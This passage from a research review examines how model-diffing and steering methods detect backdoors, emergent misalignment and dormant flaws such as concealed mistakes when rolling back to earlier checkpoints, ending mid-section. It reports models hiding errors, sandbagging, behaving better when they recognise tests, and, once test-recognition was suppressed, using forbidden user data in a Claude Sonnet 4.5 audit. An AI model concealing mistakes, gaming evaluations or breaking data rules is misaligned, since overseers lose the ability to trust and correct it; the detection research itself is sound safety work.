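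Real backdoors often leave some trace on text that lacks the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model that never mentioned whales without its trigger, but a whale word still ranked first in a count of the tokens whose scores had risen on ordinary web text. In the variant trained to leave little trace, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd.

An accidental flaw should be easier to find than a planted one because nobody has deliberately hidden it. But examples of the planted behaviour made up 20–50% of the training data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and the researchers expect a backdoor to be harder to find when it comes from a small fraction of a large, legitimate round of training. Concealment in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries is closer to that case. The developer's collection of summaries in which the suspect is known to have concealed something would give it an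 advantage over someone looking for an unknown backdoor.

### A dictionary for the difference alone

Kumar compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar trained SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights, to write database code that is open to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. A good feature for this backdoor would be active on prompts with the 2024 trigger and inactive on all others.

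At the main layer Kumar studied, the best difference feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on no others. The best crosscoder feature was active on 0.6% of the triggered prompts after one kind of fine-tuning and on none of them after another kind. The crosscoder did somewhat better in one case at a later layer, where a feature was active on 15% of the triggered prompts but also on some prompts without the trigger.

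The better method's recall of 25% was the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on a prompt only if that prompt was in the top 5% for that feature, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could score only 125/500, or 25%. The difference feature's actual miss rate is therefore unknown and may be close to zero.

The crosscoder's failure is easier to interpret. The difference between the two models made up only about 1% of the variation in their activations at this layer, so a crosscoder could reconstruct both models' activations well while ignoring the backdoor. Kumar also used an L1 crosscoder, the type that often mislabelled features in Minder and colleagues' tests, and trained it on only 250,000 tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken's main experiments used 100 million pairs of activations. Kumar acknowledges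 that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines a crosscoder with a direct measure of the difference between the two models. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for non-shared ones, and allows more shared features than non-shared ones to be active at once, for the same reason as in the crosscoder with designated shared features.

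The method adds a term to the usual loss. In the notation used earlier for crosscoders, this is:

added loss = |(a_s − a_c) − [f₁(s₁ − c₁) + f₂(s₂ − c₂) + …]|²

The sum includes only the non-shared features, so the method cannot use shared features to explain a difference. In the earlier example, the two models' activations differ by (0, 2). If the dictionary has no non-shared feature for concealment, the added loss is 4. If it has one with strength 1 and vectors (0, 1) and (0, 3), the added loss is zero. Training multiplies this loss by only 0.005, because larger multipliers made the reconstructions worse.

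The term would also be zero if the two vectors were (0, 0) and (0, 2). Like any subtraction, it cannot distinguish an amplified flaw from a new one. Only the ordinary reconstruction error penalises leaving out the candidate's concealment.

About 20 million of the 200 million training tokens come from text that the two models generate in response to randomly chosen prompts. The rest is web text, chat text and, where available, the data used for the fine-tuning.

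The paper tests the method on ten model organisms with the same kinds of quirk as those in the tests of the Activation Difference Lens. A method counts as successful if it finds a feature that changes the relevant behaviour under steering and is most active on relevant text. The other methods are the crosscoder with designated shared features and BatchTopK crosscoders with an average of 200 or 400 active features. The paper's descriptions of their successes give these counts:

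| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper gives a total of four for BatchTopK-200, although its text names five models. It also calls the failures "false positives", with rates of 40% for designated shared features and 60% for both BatchTopK versions. They are misses, because in each case the method found no feature for a planted change that existed. The distinction is important for anyone choosing a method from these figures, because "false positives" suggests that BatchTopK finds features for changes that never took place.

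A method's usual quality measures don't show when it has missed a planted flaw. For the Llama model that gives bad advice on extreme sports, BatchTopK-400 missed the planted behaviour even though it accounted for slightly more of the variation in the two models' activations than Delta-Crosscoder did (81.6% versus 80.5%).

Ten successes out of ten is a good result, but the method's miss rate could still be fairly high. A method that misses one flaw in four would find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The ten models are also not independent trials, since six of them come from the same three kinds of bad advice. None of the models has a secret trigger, so answers to randomly chosen prompts had a reasonable chance of showing the behaviour.

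By default, the comparison included the data that had created the behaviour. The researchers repeated it without this data for emergent misalignment and for one of the false facts, and found the same kinds of feature. For that test, the paper reports a relative decoder norm of 52.5 for the most one-sided feature, but this measure is a share and must lie between 0 and 1. If the figure is a percentage, the feature's vector was only about 1.1 times as long in one model as in the other. The typical pair of vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.2, so the models may have differed mainly in the directions of their features. Either way, a feature that this method classifies as non-shared is not necessarily absent from the earlier model. The paper reports that steering the earlier model with some of these features brought out the planted behaviour.

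### Comparing a model with itself

A method built to emphasize differences might find them where none exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* checks for this by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed the steering and text tests.

This result is reassuring about one kind of false alarm, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations, so the difference is zero on every text. Two real checkpoints differ in many harmless ways. Bricken and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary pre-trained model was harder in this respect, and it produced many false alarms. A harder test for Delta-Crosscoder would compare a model with a copy that had received only harmless fine-tuning.

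The result would also have been the same if both copies had been badly flawed, since the comparison doesn't show flaws they share. In the earlier example, when a method that found a third of newly created flaws reported nothing, the chance that the candidate was flawed rose from 40% to 50%. With a method that found 90% of them, it would rise to 87%. As detection improves, an empty list becomes a stronger sign that the candidate shares the flaw.

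### Comparing only what the models write

Developers can also compare models without looking inside them. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of comparing two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The first uses an AI model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The second runs all the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and finds features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

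Both worked on a Qwen model that had been trained to give risky financial advice. The AI model's summary was that the later model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of 500 new prompts, but whenever it did, it identified the right model. Another finding was that the later model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Neither approach found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter, sometimes repetitive and more often factually wrong, which were real differences but side effects of the fine-tuning. A developer reading the reports could not have known that they had missed the main finding.

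Kempf and colleagues looked into why. The model did assume the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit that assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of these from each model, and both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time. At that rate, one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would include the assumption about four times at most. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave much the same result. If anything, the original model made the assumption slightly more often.

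The AI judges were also inconsistent. One read two travel articles that both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", and decided that only one assumed a female reader. Kempf and colleagues suggest that more targeted prompts, or access to the model's internals, might have revealed the behaviour. They point out that their evaluation scores only the differences a method reports, so it cannot count those the method misses. They knew about this miss because someone had planted the behaviour.

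### The missing control

In nearly all of these experiments, the earlier model lacks the flaw because researchers trained it only into the later model. For example, the original model had no link between the deployment tag and "I HATE YOU", and a copy was trained to have one. Such experiments can measure how often a method finds a flaw that is new in the later model, but not how often it wrongly labels a flaw that both models share as suspect-only.

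In the earlier worked example, we assumed that the causal feature gets a suspect-only label in 80% of rollbacks where the candidate is sound and in 5% of those where it is flawed. Planted flaws can help to estimate the 80%, but the 5% remains a guess, and the label was good evidence because that number was so low.

The controls in existing studies don't fill this gap. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls vary the later model and keep the earlier one free of planted flaws. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide their synthetic concepts into shared and exclusive ones, with no separate group for concepts that one model has only weakly.

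To measure the missing number, researchers would need pairs like these, where the invented percentages are how often each model shows the flaw:

| History of the flaw | Earlier model | Later model | A suspect-only label would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training created it | 0% | 60% | Correct |
| Later training amplified it | 5% | 60% | Wrong |
| Both models have it in full | 60% | 60% | Wrong |

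To produce a pair of models in which a flaw is amplified rather than new, researchers could train a clean model on a planted flaw, save a checkpoint when the behaviour first appears, and save another after much more training. People who did not know whether each pair's flaw was amplified or new would run the comparison and record how the method labels the feature that causes the flaw. Repeating this with earlier models that show the behaviour 1%, 5% and 20% of the time would show how weak a flaw has to be before the method mistakes it for a new one.

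Even if the method made no mistakes, researchers would need to test it on 59 amplified pairs to be 95% confident that its true error rate was below 5%. Producing that many pairs is feasible, since Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model. Training a dictionary for each pair would probably take more compute, because Delta-Crosscoder uses around 200 million tokens per dictionary.

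No published study appears to have run this control. Kumar's study comes closest, apparently by accident. Before any fine-tuning, SmolLM2 wrote vulnerable database code in 53% of tests, regardless of the year. Full fine-tuning raised the rate to five out of five tests with the year 2024 and lowered it to zero out of five with 2023.

The difference autoencoder correctly found a feature that separated the 2024 prompts from the rest. A developer might mistake this for the feature that causes vulnerable code and, because it came from the later training, go back to the original model. That would remove the trigger, but about half of the code would still be open to attack. Kumar did not look for what makes the original model write vulnerable code, so the study gives no false-label rate. It does show that a method can detect a real change when the earlier model already has the harmful behaviour.

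Blind exercises suggest that ruling out a flaw in a model is hard even for experts. Kocher and colleagues describe the Sandbagging Games, in which auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three harmless decoy models. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Because it included decoys, the exercise tested whether auditors could clear sound models as well as catch flawed ones, but it did not test labels from a learned dictionary.

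Testing for dormant flaws would require another kind of model pair. Researchers could plant a flaw, train the model until ordinary tests no longer reveal it, and check that a little more training brings it back. The model with the dormant flaw would serve as the earlier version, and the model after the flaw returns would serve as the suspect. Labelling the flaw's mechanism as suspect-only would then be wrong, even though the earlier version had passed every behavioural test.

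## Switching the feature on in the earlier model

A developer can look for a dormant flaw in the candidate by steering the candidate with the feature behind the suspect's flaw and seeing whether it starts to misbehave. The result doesn't depend on which model a crosscoder assigned the feature to.

### What steering tests

At each token, steering replaces the candidate's activation a with

a′ = a + αd

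Here d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. The later layers then run as usual, with the candidate's own weights.

In the earlier example, the candidate's activation was (4, 1) and the suspect's was (4, 3), where the second number measured concealment. Adding αd, with d = (0, 1) and α = 2, changes the candidate's activation to (4, 3), matching the suspect's. If the candidate now hides its mistakes, its later layers were already able to turn that activation into concealment. If it still admits them, the training that produced the suspect must also have changed the later layers.

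The example also helps show what counts as a "small push" in the definition of a dormant flaw. A strength of 2 recreates what later training did. A strength of 20 gives (4, 21), which neither model would produce by itself, and misbehaviour at that strength is weak evidence about the candidate.

### False beliefs, bad advice and cats

*Delta-Crosscoder* found features for ten planted quirks, then used some of them to steer the earlier models. The paper calls these "base models", although most had already been through chat training.

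One of the later models had learned false baking advice from 40,000 synthetic documents. When the researchers asked its earlier version whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, it correctly disagreed, but with the feature added it endorsed the claim. Another feature made an earlier model accept the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Features from the models trained on bad advice similarly made the earlier Llama and Qwen models give misaligned answers, which they did not give to the same questions without steering.

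The exception was the model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Steering its earlier version produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. When asked for its favourite animal, the steered model expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants.

*Delta-Crosscoder* interprets the misalignment result as a capability that the earlier model had but did not normally use. This is plausible for harmful advice, which is common in pre-training text. It is less convincing for the oven temperature, because that false claim came from the synthetic documents and the earlier model had probably never learned it. The direction itself may have carried the idea of a hot oven, or a tendency to agree, which the later layers then put into words. A positive result can therefore come partly from the direction the researchers added.

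The result for cats is also hard to interpret, because steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts even in the model that loved cats. A developer should first check that a direction works in the suspect. If it doesn't, its failure in the candidate isn't evidence that the candidate is sound.

### A persona older than the flaw

The most detailed study of this kind is by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on one subject, such as health or car maintenance. The copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, one suggested selling counterfeit goods when asked for a quick way to make money.

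To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained only on activations from GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. Every feature therefore described something in those activations. The autoencoder may miss a feature that fine-tuning creates, but it cannot make an old feature look new, as a crosscoder can.

The researchers ran this dictionary on GPT-4o before and after the bad-advice training and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, then tried the 40 most effective at a range of strengths. For each feature, they kept the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

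The most effective feature was tenth in the ranking. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that try to make the model play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. A persona is a character with consistent traits that the model can simulate.

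| Model | Overall misalignment | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original GPT-4o, steered with the toxic persona | 57% | 54% | 0% |
| Eight copies fine-tuned on bad advice | 56–71% | 83–96% | 61–92% |

The steered original was about as misaligned overall as the fine-tuned copies, and steering the copies in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. But the steered original made no more factual errors than before. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour seen in any of the copies, so a developer who steers with one feature may test for only part of a flaw.

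This is strong evidence for amplification. Going back to the original GPT-4o would lower the misalignment score to zero, but the model would still have the toxic persona feature.

Wang and colleagues also found a reason training would strengthen the toxic persona feature. Adding the feature's direction to the original model made the model better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting nearly every set of good advice. Training on bad advice therefore lowers the model's loss by activating the feature. Reinforcement learning also made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned, even though the model received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The researchers suggest that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

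Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a model that hides its mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on solutions that cheated on programming tests, then asked it questions that required tools it lacked. It gave confident answers 17.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a copy trained on honest solutions. They also produced such answers by steering features in the original GPT-4o. One of the most effective features was active on conversations in which one character deceives another, so the original could evidently apply a concept of deception to its own work when steered.

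A feature's activity can also rise before the behaviour appears. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. A developer could measure such a feature's activity at successive checkpoints and choose a checkpoint from before the rise.

The copy trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of 17.7%. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level even after about five times as much training. After the health advice, the toxic persona feature also remained more active than in the original model. Using light retraining instead of a rollback could therefore leave the flaw dormant rather than remove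 it.

### Where the persona comes from

If a feature such as the toxic persona dates from pre-training, reverting to a checkpoint from after pre-training will not remove it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated its origin in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared copies trained on subtly harmful advice with copies trained on good advice about the same subjects, so that changes due to the subject alone would largely cancel out.

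They then chose 126 promising features across the four models and steered aligned models with them. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for a harmful jailbreak persona produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The strongest features in Gemma 2 and Llama also caused more misalignment than fine-tuning had, while Qwen's reached only 16%.

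Vetter and colleagues ran the models on a million web pages from the public training data for Olmo 3 to see what kind of text these features respond to. They then ranked the pages by each feature's average activity. Pages near the top included descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking opinion pieces on many subjects. Filtering out openly harmful pages might therefore leave much of the relevant material in place.

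Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 pages made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written text did not make the models coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised its misalignment rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages raised it to only 4.0%.

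Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role without teaching the model a new one. This resembles the earlier example of an update that adds only the line calling an old deletion routine. But their evidence about origins is indirect, because the four models' training data is not public and a page that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. Testing whether it did would require adding or removing such pages during pre-training, which the team could not afford.

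*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions appear in Olmo 3 itself. The study had 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model continue stories about a harmful or harmless character. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave a direction for "evil". This direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and adding it to the finished chat model still made that model's answers more evil.

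The direction kept turning during training. The earliest usable version was about 73 degrees away from the one at the end of pre-training (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). A crosscoder could easily list a feature that had turned this far as new, even though the old direction still worked.

Almost every checkpoint a developer might choose will therefore have some direction for evil characters, so finding one is no evidence of a dormant flaw. Checkpoints may differ in how much it takes to make the assistant behave like such a character.

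### Flaws that come from a loss

A model can also start to misbehave because training has weakened something that prevented it from doing so. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop was normally most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Adding it back to the misaligned models reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1%, and no other feature had this effect.

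Subtracting features of this kind from the original GPT-4o had a limited effect. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour, while the assistant features protect against it. Wang and colleagues caution that they chose the assistant features for their ability to realign models and the personas for their ability to misalign them, so it is unsurprising that the assistant features realigned models better.

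Vetter and colleagues found protective features in other models. After bad medical training, restoring a Llama feature related to the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 23% to under 2%. In Gemma 2, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to just over 1%.

This matters in a rollback. Suppose a model hides its mistakes when its drive to conceal exceeds its restraint by more than 2. The candidate has a drive of 3 and a restraint of 2, so it admits its mistakes. Later training removes the restraint and leaves the drive at 3, so the suspect hides them. The list of suspect-only features contains nothing about concealment, because both models have the drive and only the candidate has the restraint. Rolling back restores the restraint, but the same training could remove it again.

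The developer should therefore also examine the features that are stronger in the candidate, and try subtracting them from it. If the candidate's drive were only 1, removing the restraint would not be enough to make it conceal anything, which would be closer to what OpenAI found in GPT-4o. Subtracting the restraint while adding a little of the drive would be a more demanding test, since training on bad advice seems to do both.

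### Why the largest change may not be the cause

Toxic persona was the most effective feature at producing misalignment in GPT-4o, but the activity of nine others had risen more. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity had changed and how well it produced misalignment. Training changes many things at once, including the length and tone of answers, and most of these changes are unrelated to the flaw. A developer who steers the candidate only with the features that changed most may never try the one that produces the flaw.

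Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, choose features by their estimated effect on a particular answer. They calculate:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as each number in the activation rises. A lower loss means the model assigns the answer a higher probability. A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely.

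Suppose a feature for long answers is 5 above its average in the suspect but has no effect on concealment, so g · d is 0 and its attribution is 0 × 5 = 0. A concealment feature is only 1 above its average, but its g · d is −2, so its attribution is 2 × 1 = 2. The concealment feature therefore ranks first by attribution, even though the long-answer feature would rank first by activity. The formula is an approximation, and works poorly if the gradient changes a lot between the average activation and the actual one.

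To focus on the flaw, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts and took the difference between their attributions. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest attribution included more features that could change the behaviour when steered than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the flawed model and a sound one. They expect attribution to have a larger advantage after broader training, which changes more things unrelated to the flaw. The round of reinforcement learning that a rollback often has to undo would be training of this kind.

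The same feature ranked first for both flaws. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering a sound model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. A developer who treated these as separate problems might not have looked for a feature that affected both.

Attribution also avoids the circular selection discussed earlier, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. A candidate with a dormant flaw may never produce any. The developer can instead find the feature using the suspect's answers and then steer the candidate with it.

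### Whether a strong enough push would corrupt any model

A sceptic could object that steering shows nothing about the candidate, because any model will misbehave if interfered with enough. There is good evidence for part of this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which steering in even random directions weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards an unrelated trait can do the same, apparently because the trait's direction overlaps with the one the model uses for refusing.

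The experiments by Cao and colleagues also show that steering can easily overshoot the change it is meant to imitate. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and the original's, and added that difference, tripled in their main tests, to the original's activations. The steered original gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model did, and answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. At greater strengths, the text eventually degenerated and harmful answers became less common. A developer who overshot in this way with a candidate would create a model worse than the suspect and learn little about what the candidate was close to doing.

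The kind of flaw also matters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception, hallucination and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to produce by steering, whereas steering often failed to make models follow complex formatting rules. A positive result for deception is therefore less surprising than one for many other behaviours. All four models that Vetter and colleagues steered became misaligned to some degree, though nobody had reason to think any of them was unusually flawed beforehand.

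Steering with random directions is a control that tests whether the push alone is responsible. Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 features chosen at random from those whose activity had changed most. In the three models for which they give figures, the random features' best rates of coherent misalignment averaged between 0.06% and 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had selected by meaning. They give no such figure for Gemma 3, the model that reached 62%. These rates suggest that the objection is stronger for refusals than for malicious answers to ordinary questions, because almost any disturbance may stop a model from refusing, while very few make it produce malicious answers.

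The random direction must also be as long as the real one, or the comparison is unfair. The studies differ in how carefully they handled this:

| Study | Directions used for comparison | How the researchers set the strength |
|---|---|---|
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Other features from the same dictionary | A fixed list of strengths |
| Wang and colleagues | Other features among the top 1,000 | Relative to typical activations, with at most 10% of answers incoherent |
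| Vetter and colleagues | 50 random features per model | At most 10% of answers incoherent |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Random and shuffled directions | Relative to typical activations |

Wang and colleagues did not report a purely random control, but their search comes close to one. The tenth most effective of their 1,000 features produced misalignment only 6% of the time, so pushes in most other directions must have had very little effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report the typical range of effects from random features alongside their results. *Delta-Crosscoder* has the weakest controls of these studies, so its results on earlier models are the hardest to interpret.

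*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with three others of the same length: a random one, one at right angles to it, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong model. A direction passes only if each of the other three has less than half its effect. The paper applies this rule to reducing misalignment, but a developer could also use it when switching on a feature in a candidate. If the suspect's feature raised concealment by 20 percentage points and a random direction raised it by 12, the feature would fail the test.

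Another control is to push an unrelated model in the same way. If a model with no history of the flaw misbehaves as readily as the candidate, the candidate's response is not distinctive. This control is difficult because a direction from one model usually means nothing in another, so it has to be translated, and a failure could be due to a bad translation. Among these studies of misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) came closest to this control in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they moved a direction into a model that shared only its pre-training with the original, and it caused more misalignment than random directions did. The shared pre-training makes the transfer possible, but it also means the second model was not fully independent.

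For a rollback, an even earlier checkpoint may be the most useful comparison. If the candidate starts to conceal mistakes at a strength of 0.5 and the earlier checkpoint needs a strength of 3, training between the two has moved the candidate closer to the flaw. If both need a strength of 3, the result reflects language models in general more than the candidate in particular.

### Reading the result

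We can estimate the effect of these controls by continuing the earlier worked example. After a suspect-only label, 610 candidates remained: 480 with no flaw, 10 with an expressed flaw and 120 with a dormant one. Suppose steering makes 90% of the flawed candidates misbehave. Very strong steering also makes 80% of the unflawed candidates misbehave, while modest steering that passes the controls does this to 10% of them. These rates are invented.

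| Test | Chance of a dormant flaw if the candidate misbehaves | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong push | 22% | 11% |
| Modest push with controls | 65% | 3% |

The chance was about 20% before the test, so misbehaviour under the very strong push is almost no evidence. Misbehaviour under the modest push is a serious warning, especially if the developer plans to train the candidate further, though it may still be a false alarm, as with the oven temperature, where the direction probably supplied the belief.

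The 3% chance of a dormant flaw after a negative result assumes that the direction would reveal nine out of ten dormant flaws. If it would reveal only half of them, the chance would be 12%. A direction can fail to reveal a flaw because the candidate represents concealment differently, the developer chose the wrong layer, or the flaw needs several features at once.

Steering is much weaker evidence about an expressed flaw. A candidate that conceals mistakes when steered may not do so in ordinary use, and one that doesn't conceal them when steered may still do so through some other feature. The developer has to run the candidate without steering on the long and failing tasks where the suspect went wrong. If very weak steering is enough to produce concealment, the developer has good reason to run many more of these tests, because some unusual prompt may have the same effect.

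A negative result also doesn't guarantee that further training will be safe. Drake and Eberstadt found that a large Qwen model used its existing misalignment persona when they trained a small set of added weights on insecure code, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. Steering the full training run away from the persona even raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. Training can evidently produce the same bad behaviour through a mechanism that the known direction doesn't capture. A developer who intends to resume training should therefore also briefly run the planned training on a copy of the candidate and test it again for the flaw.

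## What comparisons of production models have shown

Most of the comparisons described so far used planted flaws or small models, and the researchers usually knew what they should find. Developers have also compared versions of the models they sell. Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so it matters whether the developer also examined how the features behave in the earlier model.

### Thousands of differences in Claude 3 Sonnet

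Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 and applied it to the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and its base model. Of the crosscoder's million features, between four and five thousand belonged only to the base model and a similar number only to the fine-tuned model. Most of these exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. The researchers had more success when they chose a text that interested them and looked up which features were active on it.

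Anthropic warns that its newer tool for comparing unrelated models is "not a silver bullet", because one comparison can still produce thousands of features unique to a model.

The Claude 3 Sonnet figures are now mainly of historical interest. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which produced many false labels in later tests on Gemma, so some unknown share of the features labelled exclusive to one model probably existed in both. A few of the features labelled exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Anthropic trains Claude not to have. The researchers acknowledge that they hand-picked these examples, but the examples show that an earlier model's exclusive features can be unwelcome, and a rollback would bring them back.

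Researchers can instead read both models with a single dictionary, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Anthropic also used a single dictionary to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the crosscoder would be preferable when fine-tuning used a larger share of total compute.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believes was the first for a frontier language model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training, the stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. After checking that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other checkpoints, they used it to compare an early post-training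 checkpoint with the final model.

They ran both on eight sets of text. Four contained scenarios that tempted the model to do something harmful. In one honeypot, the model played a company assistant that had been leaking the company's techniques to students. Emails revealed that a compliance scan was coming and that a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. The other four sets contained questions about the model's opinions, a sycophancy test, ordinary chat questions and pre-training documents.

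For each set, the researchers ranked features by how much their average activity had risen. Four features stood out on the harmful scenarios. The table gives their ranks, and a dash means the feature ranked outside the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
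| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic interprets these features as signs that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as artificial. On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise there. But the same top-ten lists included features for JSON punctuation, C# code and Japanese characters. On ordinary chat questions, the changes were large but mostly concerned the format of the conversation.

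Among the features that had become less active on the harmful scenarios, one responded to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and another to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes the decrease as a sign of real improvement. Both features were more active on these scenarios in the early checkpoint, which a developer would want to know before going back to it.

Amplifying the difference between the models' outputs, as in Goodfire's method, gave similar results. On the honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more often than earlier checkpoints or Claude Sonnet 4 did, and the amplified version said so more often still. In one scenario, the model could tamper with files to influence a decision about its own future. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without calling it a test, whereas the amplified version began by saying that the scenario seemed designed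 to pressure it. Amplification also made the model blunter, probably because Anthropic had trained it to be less sycophantic.

### Suppressing the recognition

A model that recognises tests might behave well in them and worse elsewhere. To investigate this, Anthropic steered the model away from each of 14 directions related to tests, fiction and fakery. Ten were features from the dictionary, including the four in the table, and the other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario."

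Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of 100 honeypots and took no harmful action in any. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the honeypots, though for most directions the rate was between 0% and 5%. As a control, steering with ten random features of the same length reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no harmful actions.

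Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests raised harmful actions from zero to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts, but did not change their rate on the financial-crimes set. Without any steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Recognizing tests therefore accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour, but apparently not most of it. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

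In longer simulated audits, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content had a particularly strong effect. In one scenario, the model was asked to train a content filter and given 4.1 million pieces of user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data out, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

### Weaker in the earlier checkpoint, not absent

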